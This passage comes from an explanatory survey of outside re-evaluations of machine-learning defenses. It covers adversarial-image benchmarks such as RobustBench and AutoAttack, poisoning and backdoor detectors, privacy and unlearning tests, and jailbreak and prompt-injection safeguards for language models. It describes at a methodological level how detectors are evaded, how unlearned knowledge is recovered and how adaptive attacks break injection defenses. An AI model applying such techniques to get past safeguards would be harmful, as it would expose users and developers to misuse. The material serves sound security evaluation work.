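| Bilateral adversarial training, second network | 58.6% | 5 | 29.35% | 21 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.04% | 17 | 44.04% | 10 |

Someone choosing the defense with the highest published figure in early 2020 would have picked adversarial interpolation, which was more than 20 points worse than the basic method it was meant to improve on. Four of the top five published figures were wrong by 23 points or more. This is expected when testing quality varies a lot, because a weak test raises a model's figure, so sorting by published figures moves the badly tested models to the top.

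Peer review did not reliably screen out these models. Leading conferences had accepted the papers behind seven of the nine, and a conference had rejected the other two papers, including the one on adversarial interpolation.

High ordinary accuracy was also a warning sign. Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on unaltered images, but seven of the 25 models seemed to have avoided most of that loss, with ordinary accuracies of 89.9% or higher. All seven had gaps of more than 15 points. This warning sign no longer works, because the best defended models today come close to undefended ones in ordinary accuracy.

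Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on six models with random components, using a modified AutoAttack that averages over many runs. All nine results were below the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points. For six of the tests, the designers had published only graphs, so the published figures used for comparison are approximate.

The typical gap here is far smaller than the gaps that specialists found with custom attacks. One reason is that many of these 25 defenses are variations on adversarial training, which has a good record. Another is that AutoAttack is not tailored to individual defenses, so its figures are also upper bounds on robustness and the true gaps may be larger.

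### RobustBench in 2026

Croce, Hein and six colleagues then turned the comparison into the RobustBench leaderboard. An earlier website had collected robustness claims and relied on outsiders to submit attacks, but Croce and colleagues found that submissions were too rare to keep its results up to date. RobustBench therefore starts with an AutoAttack score for every entry and adds outside results when they arrive.

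The organizers restrict which models they accept so that one test is fair to all of them. A model must have usable gradients, involve no randomness, and run no search or optimization of its own when it labels an image. Designers must also have a public paper and share the trained model with the organizers, but they don't have to release it publicly. If designers have run AutoAttack themselves but haven't yet shared the model, the organizers may temporarily list the result as "unverified".

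These rules exclude many of the defenses in the expert studies, such as random resizing and filters that round pixel values. Croce and colleagues argue that such unproven defenses mostly make attacks harder to run without making the model more robust, but they concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard. A small gap on RobustBench is evidence about defenses that are easy to test, and it may not generalize to the hard-to-test defenses that produce the largest gaps elsewhere.

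Next to the columns for the AutoAttack score and the lowest known score, a third column flags scores that may be unreliable. AutoAttack raises the flag when Square Attack brings accuracy more than 0.2 points below where the three gradient attacks left it. Square Attack works with less information because it doesn't use gradients, so if it succeeds where the others failed, the gradients are probably misleading.

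In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench listed 98 defended models. For 16 of them, the lowest known score was below the AutoAttack score. In 12 of those cases, the lower score came from the designers' own tests and differed by at most 0.37 points. In the other four, attacks adapted to the particular model lowered the score by 2 to 11 points. The two scores were identical for the remaining 82 models, and a reader can't tell whether adapted attacks on those models failed or were never tried. The reliability flag was marked "unknown" for 31 of the 98 models.

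The clearest current example is MeanSparse, the filtering step added to a network after training. The leaderboard lists three networks both with and without it, so readers can work out what the filter contributes. The third row comes from the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes.

| Underlying network | Alone, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
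|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The filter raises the AutoAttack score of all three networks by 1 to 2 points. Under the adapted attack, however, each filtered network scores lower than the same network without the filter does under AutoAttack. The apparent gain was gradient masking. The filter may also do slight harm, but this is less certain because the plain networks have not all faced equally varied attacks. RobustBench does not flag any of the three entries. The errors are only 2 or 3 points, but differences of that size determine which model is first on the leaderboard. On CIFAR-100, a MeanSparse model would rank first by AutoAttack score but ranks second by the lowest known score.

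At least eight of the 98 models come from papers whose lead author also helps run RobustBench. This overlap between designers and organizers would be a more serious problem if the test involved judgment, but its settings are fixed and its code is public, so anyone with the model can repeat the run and should get nearly the same number. The organizers have more discretion over which entries get an additional adapted attack.

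The CIFAR-10 table has no entries from papers later than 2024, but researchers still treat AutoAttack as the normal test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a new defense, describes AutoAttack as the standard tool for measuring robustness.

### Weaknesses that a fixed test misses

k-winners-take-all is a defense that keeps only the k largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the output jumps around and the gradient is a poor guide. Its designers published 52.4% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's test, the cross-entropy attack left 39.99%, the ratio attack left 32.34%, and FAB failed on every image. Square Attack left 20.44%, and the four together left 18.50%.

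AutoAttack thus exposed most, but not all, of the model's weakness. Repeated restarts of Square Attack lowered the same model's accuracy to 7.40%, and the custom attack by Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy of a different network with this defense to almost zero. The organizers introduced the reliability flag because of this case.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) report a more extreme failure in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They put a small image-cleaning network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the small network, very gently, for at most one pass through the data. The combined model kept its ordinary accuracy, and a 50-step gradient attack with five restarts lowered it by only a few points. But a substitute-gradient attack, of the kind used against defenses that hide their gradients, succeeded nearly every time.

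This was surprising because the small network has no rounding, compression or randomness, the usual causes of gradient masking. It also has a direct connection from input to output, which normally keeps gradients usable. Boytsov and colleagues repeated the procedure on three image datasets and several types of network, and it produced the effect every time.

Square Attack still worked to some extent because it doesn't need gradients. To counter it, the defense used three such models and picked one at random for each query, which disrupted the comparisons Square Attack makes between steps. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the cleaning networks, this ensemble scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, far above any model on the leaderboard, but only 18.2% under an adapted attack.

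RobustBench would reject the ensemble because it involves randomness. But people also run AutoAttack on their own models, outside the leaderboard, and the software is less strict. The researchers, who ran into the problem themselves, say it prints an easily missed warning and recommends a version for randomized models, which contains only gradient attacks. Someone who knew the field would have distrusted a 90.8% score, but the same trick on a weaker model could give a believable number.

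A fixed test can also become less informative as designers use it. If they try AutoAttack on every draft of a defense and keep the draft with the best score, they select partly for real robustness and partly for whatever makes AutoAttack in particular fail, even if they don't intend to. Croce and colleagues give such over-adaptation as a reason for inviting outside attacks, but they don't estimate how much of it has happened. The MeanSparse results are consistent with over-adaptation, although a designer who never looked at AutoAttack could have produced them too.

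Researchers can tune attacks too closely to defenses in the same way. They often test new attacks on the same two well-known models. On one of them, the best and second-best attacks on record differ by 0.03 points, so another small improvement there is little evidence of how well an attack would work on other models.

Some criticism concerns AutoAttack's strength in general. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* reports that, unlike other methods, AutoAttack becomes less effective as images get larger. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) mentions that a newer attack, Margin Decomposition, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, but this single-author preprint reports the result secondhand and doesn't give the size of the differences. Croce and colleagues promised to switch if another attack requiring similar computation did better across many models, but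 they had not done so by April 2026.

### The same attack in different software

The result of a standard attack can depend on the code used to run it. *AttackBench* (2024) introduces a system for comparing attacks, because researchers who proposed a new attack had usually shown it beating older ones under conditions they chose themselves. It compares more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks in over 800 configurations, and finds that only a few do better than the rest and that bugs keep many from finding good solutions or from running at all.

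*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, describes how the scoring works. Each attack gets the same budget of model queries and gradient calculations. The researchers plot the model's accuracy against the size of the permitted change, which gives one curve per attack, and a lower curve means a stronger attack. The lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each size forms a reference curve. An attack's score, called optimality, depends on the area between its curve and the reference. An attack that matches the reference everywhere scores 100%.

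Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. One of the strongest was APGD, the search procedure behind AutoAttack's cross-entropy and ratio attacks. On CIFAR-10, the version of APGD in the software library AdvLib had an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in another library, ART, had 26%. The researchers attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of error measure.

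So two teams can both report in good faith that they tested with APGD, even though one may have run a much weaker attack. An optimality score does not translate directly into points of robust accuracy, so the comparison can't show how large a robustness gap the ART version would cause. The reference curve is also limited to the attacks used to build it, so if all 102 miss a weakness, the best of them still scores close to 100%.

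To judge a robustness claim, a reader needs to know the attack's library, version and settings as well as its name. A rerun with the original code is better still.

### How far a proof settles the matter

All of these disputes arise because attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified robustness gives a lower bound. If C is the certified figure, R the true robust accuracy and R(A) the accuracy under the attacks someone has tried, then:

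C ≤ R ≤ R(A)

A future attack on the same model, images and threat model can therefore lower the measured figure by R(A) − C at most.

In tests of one model for handwritten digits, the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range. The designers published an accuracy of 96.38% under their own attacks, along with a proof method that guarantees at least 93.32%, so an outside evaluation could lower the published figure by at most 3.06 points. Croce and Hein measured 93.96%, which is 2.42 points lower. The true accuracy under attack can be at most 0.64 points below their result, or 64 of the 10,000 test digits. Adversarial interpolation came without a proof, so an outside evaluation could have lowered its published 68.7% to any value down to zero.

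The certified model was also the most robust of the nine digit models in the comparison, so its guarantee did not come with lower measured robustness. On color photographs, certified models usually do measure as less robust. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defenses could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large.

A certificate also depends on the computer program that produces it, called a verifier, which can have bugs. In another secondhand account, Talluri reports that He and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers and found bugs in three established ones. A bug removes the reason to accept a verifier's certificates unchecked, though it does not make all of them wrong.

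Rounding can also make a proof fail. Many proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers typically keep only about seven significant digits. At that precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. If a model's scores for two classes are nearly equal, rounding can reverse their order, and the network may give a wrong label that the proof had ruled out. A careful verifier allows for rounding at every step. A reader of the certificate has to check whether the verifier did this, and whether the network in use runs on the kind of arithmetic the verifier assumed.

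Attacks can partly check a certificate. If an attack finds a harmful change within the limit for an image that the verifier had certified, the certificate for that image is false. If AutoAttack had left the digit model with 93.0% accuracy, below the guaranteed 93.32%, either the proof or the attack code would have contained a mistake. The actual 93.96% is consistent with the proof but doesn't confirm it, since an attack can miss harmful changes. Confirming a certificate requires examining the verifier or repeating the proof with a different verifier.

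## Re-evaluations of poisoning, privacy and unlearning defenses

Someone who attacks an image classifier needs only the finished model and can try thousands of altered images on it with little computation. A poisoner changes the training data instead, so a tester has to train a model to see the damage. A privacy attacker uses the model to learn about its training data. In unlearning, developers try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, and the attacker tries to recover it.

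Testers have found weaknesses in poisoning, privacy and unlearning defenses that the usual tests missed. But the robustness gap is harder to calculate than for images, because testers rarely compare their results with the designers' published figures. Most instead run both a standard test and a stronger one, and compare the two.

### Filters for poisoned training data

A common defense against poisoning is data sanitization, which discards training examples that look unusual. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five of these defenses on two-class problems. One discards examples far from the average of their class, and another discards examples with no close neighbors. The attacker knew the defender's training procedure and test data, and could add poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the training set.

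The filters stopped every older attack tested, so a designer who tried only those attacks would have reported that the filters worked. The new attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%, and raised the error rate of a program that judges whether film reviews are positive from 12% to 29%.

The neighbor filter failed because the attacker can add many copies of a poisoned example, which become one another's close neighbors. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the simple classifiers they used, copies of two examples can do as much damage as a more scattered set. To get past the filters that use class averages, which a few examples barely move, the attack searched only among examples those filters would keep.

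This search takes a lot of computation because each change to the poison also changes the trained model. One of the attacks was too slow to run on the film reviews. A faster attack first picks a model that fits the training data but fails on the test data, then looks for poisoned examples that would lead training to that model.

The filters held up on one task, telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Steinhardt and others had already proved that two of the filters together limit the damage on this task when the share of poison is small. With 30% poison, one of the new attacks raised the error rate by 7.5 percentage points, but an older specialized attack had raised it by 39, so the new attack was a poor measure of the filters' strength at that level. The evaluation was also not fully independent, since Steinhardt, one of the evaluators, had helped propose one of the five filters.

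Attackers can also poison a model through federated learning, in which many devices train their own copies of a model and a central server combines them without collecting the data. Some combining rules are meant to tolerate "Byzantine" devices, which may send the server anything. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) describes attacks on four such rules. The attacks substantially raised error rates on four real-world datasets. The researchers then adapted two defenses against ordinary data poisoning, and one of them worked in some cases.

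### Detectors of planted triggers

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model during training. A model with a backdoor might classify road signs correctly except those with a certain sticker, which is called the trigger. Researchers calculate the attack success rate over inputs that contain the trigger.

Many detectors assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in the network's inner layers. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirms that this holds for a wide range of existing attacks. It then introduces attacks that break the assumption by weakening the link between the trigger and the wrong label and by varying how they plant the trigger. Detectors that rely on separate clusters did poorly against these attacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor defense must assume something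 about the data or the attack, because otherwise there is no way to define which examples are poisoned. A tester can therefore start by looking for an attack that violates the defense's assumption.

Many designers of defenses don't consider an adaptive attacker. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that about 58% considered one. They write in their introduction that defenses are "almost never" tested against adaptive attackers, but their count contradicts this. The newest of the five most commonly used attacks dates from 2021.

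They also ran 16 defenses themselves. Their 2,798 successful experiments, excluding two defenses and any runs that timed out, took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. On ImageNet, only one defense, Metasift, nearly eliminated the backdoor while keeping the model useful, with 66% to 80% accuracy on clean images. The others either left the backdoor working or ruined the model.

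Most designers had tested their defenses on other images, so these failures are not robustness gaps in the strict sense. More than 73% of the defenses in the review had been tested on small images such as CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The results still show that success on small images often doesn't carry over to larger ones.

Backdoor research has no equivalent of AutoAttack. Public benchmarks exist, but *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that they change little after release, so a defense tuned to their attacks can look more robust than it is. About 65% of backdoor papers at AI conferences report the attack success rate, but only 48% report accuracy on clean inputs. Without the second figure, readers can't tell whether a defense stops the backdoor only by making the model much less accurate.

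Some of the outside evidence comes from developers of competing defenses. *TED-LaST* (2025) proposes a new detector and reports that adaptive attacks weaken three earlier ones. The new detector's designers had an interest in that result, but it may still be correct.

### The most exposed training record

The usual privacy test is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. If the records come from patients with a certain disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. In a strong version of the attack, the attacker trains many models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles more.

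Researchers often report the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies while wrongly accusing at most 0.1% of the records that were not used. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, object that this share is an average. If TPRₓ is the chance that the attack recognizes record x when it was in the training data, and there are n training records, the reported figure is:

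TPR = (1/n) · Σₓ TPRₓ

Their extreme example is a "defense" that publishes whether one named person's record was in the training data, and nothing else. That person has no privacy, but if there are 25,000 training records, the attacker identifies only 0.004% of them, which looks like excellent privacy. Adding more records makes the figure look even better.

Real data has the same problem, but it is milder. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the attack identified about 4% of training images overall. Aerni and colleagues then measured each image separately, again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time, but the average over the 500 most exposed images, 1% of the collection, was 63%.

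Measuring each image separately took 20,000 trained models, because it takes thousands of training runs to measure an error rate of one in a thousand. The more efficient method needs only 64 models and 500 "canaries", which are planted records chosen to be as exposed as the worst real ones. Each canary is left out of half of the models, which gives 16,000 guesses about absent canaries. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the attacker may get 16 of them wrong.

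They applied this method to five defenses, and measured leakage was between two and more than 50 times higher than in the average-based test. The failures had different causes:

- **HAMP** scrambles the model's confidence scores but keeps the order of its answers. The standard attack identified 2.1% of members. An attack that ignored the scores and looked only at the predicted labels nearly tripled that, even before the evaluators turned to canaries.
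- **Data-free distillation** trains the final model only on synthetic images. Some researchers had argued that it was private because the synthetic images did not look like the originals. It was among the most private of the five by the average, but the attack identified 72.2% of mislabeled canaries.
- **SELENA** trains several models on overlapping parts of the data and teaches a final model only with answers from models that had not seen the record in question. Its designers proved that this step leaks nothing about a record if the attacker asks only about that record, but the proof ignores similar records. The attack identified 13.8% of mislabeled canaries, and 52.7% when a duplicate could also be in the training data.

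Some real records resemble the artificial canaries. Aerni and colleagues found mislabeled records with near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, although SELENA's designers had suggested that such records were unlikely in practice. The most exposed real images also included mislabeled ones, such as people labeled "truck". However, the results cover only one dataset. The evaluators also rebuilt all five defenses themselves, so the before-and-after figures don't exactly measure errors in the original papers.

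They also compared the defenses with DP-SGD, a training method that limits the influence of each record and adds noise. With enough noise, it offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy. The evaluators kept accuracy at 91% by adding so little noise that the guarantee was meaningless. Even so, the other defenses with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as DP-SGD.

### Rebuilding faces from a model

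A model inversion attack reconstructs recognizable training data, such as the face of a person the model learned to identify. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested nine defenses against a standard attack that uses an image generator to search for a face the target model recognizes. They then changed the error measure that guides the search and made the search's initial steps ten times larger. They used a separate classifier to check whether each reconstructed face matched the right person.

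The table gives the share of matches for one type of network trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. A lower share means better privacy.

| Defense | Standard attack | Strongest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

NegLS fell from first to second place among the five defenses, behind TL-DMI, and its measured leakage rose more than sixfold. On a second face dataset, the new attacks raised its leakage only from 34.0% to 35.9%. The figures in the first column come from the evaluators' own runs of the standard attack, so they may differ from those the designers published.

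The original NegLS evaluation included attacks with a different error measure and attacks with larger steps, but did not combine the two. Although this was more thorough than testing with a single attack, it still missed a weakness. Smith and colleagues obtained the 69.2% figure with an error measure inspired by NegLS, which they also combined with larger steps.

The classifier used to evaluate the reconstructed faces can also distort the result. For one adversarially trained model, the usual evaluation classifier recognized 43.0% of the faces, while an adversarially trained one recognized 90.1% of the same images. For the undefended model, the same switch lowered the rate from 82.3% to 46.3%. A published leakage rate therefore depends partly on the choice of evaluation classifier, a problem that does not arise when testers only check an image's label.

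### Knowledge that comes back

Developers want language models to forget dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons. The simplest test is to ask the model questions about that material. A model can fail to answer because it no longer has the knowledge or because it has learned not to show it. In the second case, an attacker may be able to recover the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two. They took unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, and had the model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and asked about the remaining fifth. Since knowing one fact didn't help to guess another, any improvement on the held-out facts had to come from knowledge still in the model. They measured:

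Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are measured on the held-out facts. Guessing at random among four answers gives 25% accuracy, so if the original model scored 70%, random guessing would still give a recovery rate of about 36%.

For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods. Two of the methods had looked successful when the researchers only asked the model the questions. Deeb and Roger also retrained models supplied by the designers of two defenses, RMU and RepNoise, so faulty reimplementation can't explain the results for those models. Retraining recovered most of the accuracy that the RMU model had lost, and the retrained RepNoise model did as well as the original.

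The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model shortly before unlearning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, so accuracy was close to the 31.2% for a model that had never seen the birthdays. Some unlearning tests use facts taught this way, which may make a method look more robust than it would be on knowledge from original training.

Retraining requires access to the model's weights or to a service that lets customers retrain it. If the developer offers neither, recovering facts by retraining does not refute a claim that ordinary users cannot recover them. Deeb and Roger accept that hiding knowledge well enough could suffice for safety, but they consider this hard to verify.

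Other tests also show that the knowledge often survives unlearning. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Łucki and colleagues restored most hazardous abilities in an RMU model by retraining it on as few as ten unrelated examples. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a newer method and reports that it suffers in the paper's own retraining test. *REBEL* (2026) describes an attack that, without retraining the model, evolves prompts until the model reveals the material. The attack recovered knowledge that standard tests, including some based on retraining, had underestimated.

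Researchers still have no agreed test for the robustness of unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that the methods that best resist retraining on the forgotten topic can do worse than others after retraining on an unrelated one. A designer can therefore make a method look better by choosing which of the two results to report.

### Defenses that few outsiders have tested

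Outside researchers now test unlearning methods fairly often. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes retraining as a common test and says studies consistently find that much of the unlearned knowledge returns. Researchers have also repeatedly examined membership-inference defenses, and Aerni and colleagues left out several well-known ones because others had already broken them.

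Re-evaluations cover other defenses less thoroughly. Smith and colleagues found only limited adaptive testing in papers on model-inversion defenses. Abad and colleagues reran 16 backdoor defenses, all with working public code. All but two of the 183 papers they reviewed came from nine conferences, so the full literature is larger. The poisoning studies date from 2018 and 2019 and cover five filters and four combining rules. If nobody has published an attack that breaks a newer filter or combining rule, that may be because nobody has done the training runs needed to look for one.

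## Published and outside results for language-model safeguards

Attackers target language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads.

Testers can't search for attack prompts as efficiently as they search for altered images, because words can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixel values can. One well-known program makes about 256,000 queries to the model to find a single string of 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nasr and colleagues write that skilled people routinely outperform such programs, and that designers of language-model defenses usually test against a fixed list of old attack prompts or run a general-purpose program with limited computation. They consider this worse than the testing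 of image defenses a decade earlier.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Their own study, from October 2025, used four kinds of attack on twelve defenses. The first follows gradients, as attacks on images do. The second trains a language model to write better attack prompts by rewarding its successes. The third is an evolutionary search that keeps and rewrites the most promising prompts. The fourth relies on human attackers, for which the evaluators held an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defense, the evaluators chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They checked successful attacks by hand because automatic graders can be fooled too.

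Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defense, the table gives the new rate under automated attack, and the earlier rate where Nasr and colleagues give one in their discussion of the defense.

| Defense | Approach | Earlier rate | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text to be trusted | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | as low as 1% | over 95% |
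| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on known attacks | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on known attacks | – | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains on known attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | – | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | – | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the model can still repeat a secret word | near 0% | bypassed every time |
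| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | – | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

The evaluators, not the designers, obtained the two 1% figures by testing Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching against the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for AI agents. The figures show how much a standard test can miss, but not that the designers overstated anything. Meta SecAlign allows a cleaner comparison because its designers published the 2% figure themselves and the evaluators used the same kind of AgentDojo tasks.

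Data Sentinel's designers counted how often the detector missed an attack, whereas the evaluators required the attack to get past the detector and also make the model do the attacker's task. In their tests, the model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defense.

MELON's protection depended partly on attackers not knowing about it. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Because the method is public, the 95% figure is the relevant one for a determined attacker.

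On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, the competition participants collectively broke every scenario, while the automated search broke 69%, so an evaluator who ran only the search would have missed working attacks in nearly a third of them. The comparison favors the humans because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. But a public product also faces many attackers, so the collective result is more relevant.

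Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. They gave their own attacks a large computing budget to test whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Both matter to someone deciding whether to install a cheap filter. The evaluators were not equally independent of every defense, since several work at Google DeepMind and Model Armor is a Google product. Their attacks still broke Model Armor, as they did the other defenses.

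### Two products that broke and two that held

Most of the twelve defenses are single components, but a company that sells access to a model can combine several, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its reasoning before it answers.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested such products in mid-2026 through the companies' developer interfaces. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) divided known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester assembled another 500. They prepared 360 forbidden requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on a few requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set.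 They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

| Model | Developer | Random, of 1,000 | Expert, of 500 | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

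The two zeros are meaningful because the same attacks worked hundreds of times on the other models, so the test could detect weak safeguards. The testers also screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak than the high setting they used for the other two. The companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, held up as well. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had no obvious leaning toward this result, since he was until recently fairly pessimistic about defenses against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

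However, the test could have missed many jailbreaks. If the 1,000 random combinations were a simple random sample, finding no jailbreaks among them would still be compatible with about 0.3% of all combinations working, or 300,000 of 100 million. In a check against human judgments, the automatic grader also missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, while wrongly flagging only 2.3% of failed ones. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and the grader could have missed a borderline jailbreak of the other two models.

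The largest limitation is that Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks. They left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, because these cost much more to run, but they note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Adaptive attacks raised Meta SecAlign's rate from 2% to 96%. The leaderboard doesn't show how Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would do against them.

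FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), presents the result as a minimum standard, not a certificate of safety. But it claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information out of Grok 4.5 in every area tested. The technical report supports only the weaker claim that $58 is the estimated cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one area. None of the 500 expert combinations was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology. The previous version, Grok 4.3, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, so SpaceXAI had apparently improved that one area.

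A robustness gap cannot be calculated from the leaderboard because there are no matching figures from the developers. According to the announcement, companies have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with their last one. Other outside tests find similarly large differences between companies. Scores on the July 2026 security index from F5 Labs (2026), a security company's research group, range from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3.

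### One message or a whole conversation

Many public tests of model safety send one forbidden request and grade one answer. After a refusal, a real attacker can rephrase the request, claim a different purpose or split the task into harmless-looking pieces. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the networking and security company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models with 2,006 single messages per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all models.

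| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Which model looks safest depends on the test. GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest attack success rates for single messages, but nine of the other 14 models had lower rates in conversation. Turning on reasoning, a setting in which the model works through a problem before answering, halved the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast in conversation, so a published figure for that model would mean little unless it stated whether reasoning was on.

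Attacks on Amazon's Nova models succeeded much less often in conversations than in single messages. This seems odd, because an attacker who may send several messages can always stop after the first. For the same requests, the best multi-turn attacker must succeed at least as often as the best single-turn attacker, so the two tests must differ in something besides the number of turns. They seem to cover different subjects, with hate speech and profanity prominent in the single messages and murder and the extraction of hidden prompts prominent in the conversations. The multi-turn attacks may also have been poorly suited to the Nova models. The same differences could explain some of the increase in attack success for the other models.

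Cisco also tested base models without the content filters or special instructions that a finished product may have. Chang argues in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that such guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it. That is plausible, but Cisco did not measure how large the reduction is. The prompts were selected partly because they had worked well before, so the percentages do not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

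### Government tests and developers' system cards

Government testers often report how long experts take to find a jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK government's AI Security Institute says his team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for a narrow set of biological-misuse requests. Jailbreaking the same model for other harmful categories took about ten minutes.

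The biological safeguards thus took about 30 times as much work to defeat, which is a substantial success for their designers. Davies attributes such gains to targeted investment by companies, such as in separate classifiers that detect harmful conversations. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he contrasts a roughly 40-fold gain from targeted work with more capable models' tendency to be only slightly more robust. He says that all the safeguards were still vulnerable.

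Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 lists a 0.41% success rate for adaptive prompt injections in coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. AgentShield, a security vendor, reports in *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate* that the card for Opus 4.8 lists a 31.5% rate for Anthropic's browser agent before any safeguards engaged. Both accounts are secondhand. If they are right, Anthropic published rates of 2.09% and 31.5% for the same model in different products, so either figure alone could mislead a reader.

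The meaning of a low rate also depends on how many tries an attacker gets. The coding test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Suppose 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is then:

1 − (1 − 0.0041)^200 ≈ 56%

The successes probably cluster in a few weak scenarios, so the true figure for a typical scenario would be lower. But even a very low success rate per attempt is consistent with the institute's finding that patient experts get past the safeguards.

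The institute measured how much work a jailbreak takes, in hours, while the developer's system-card percentages measure how often prompt injections succeed, so the difference between the two results cannot be calculated.

### Claude Code, from 0% to 80%

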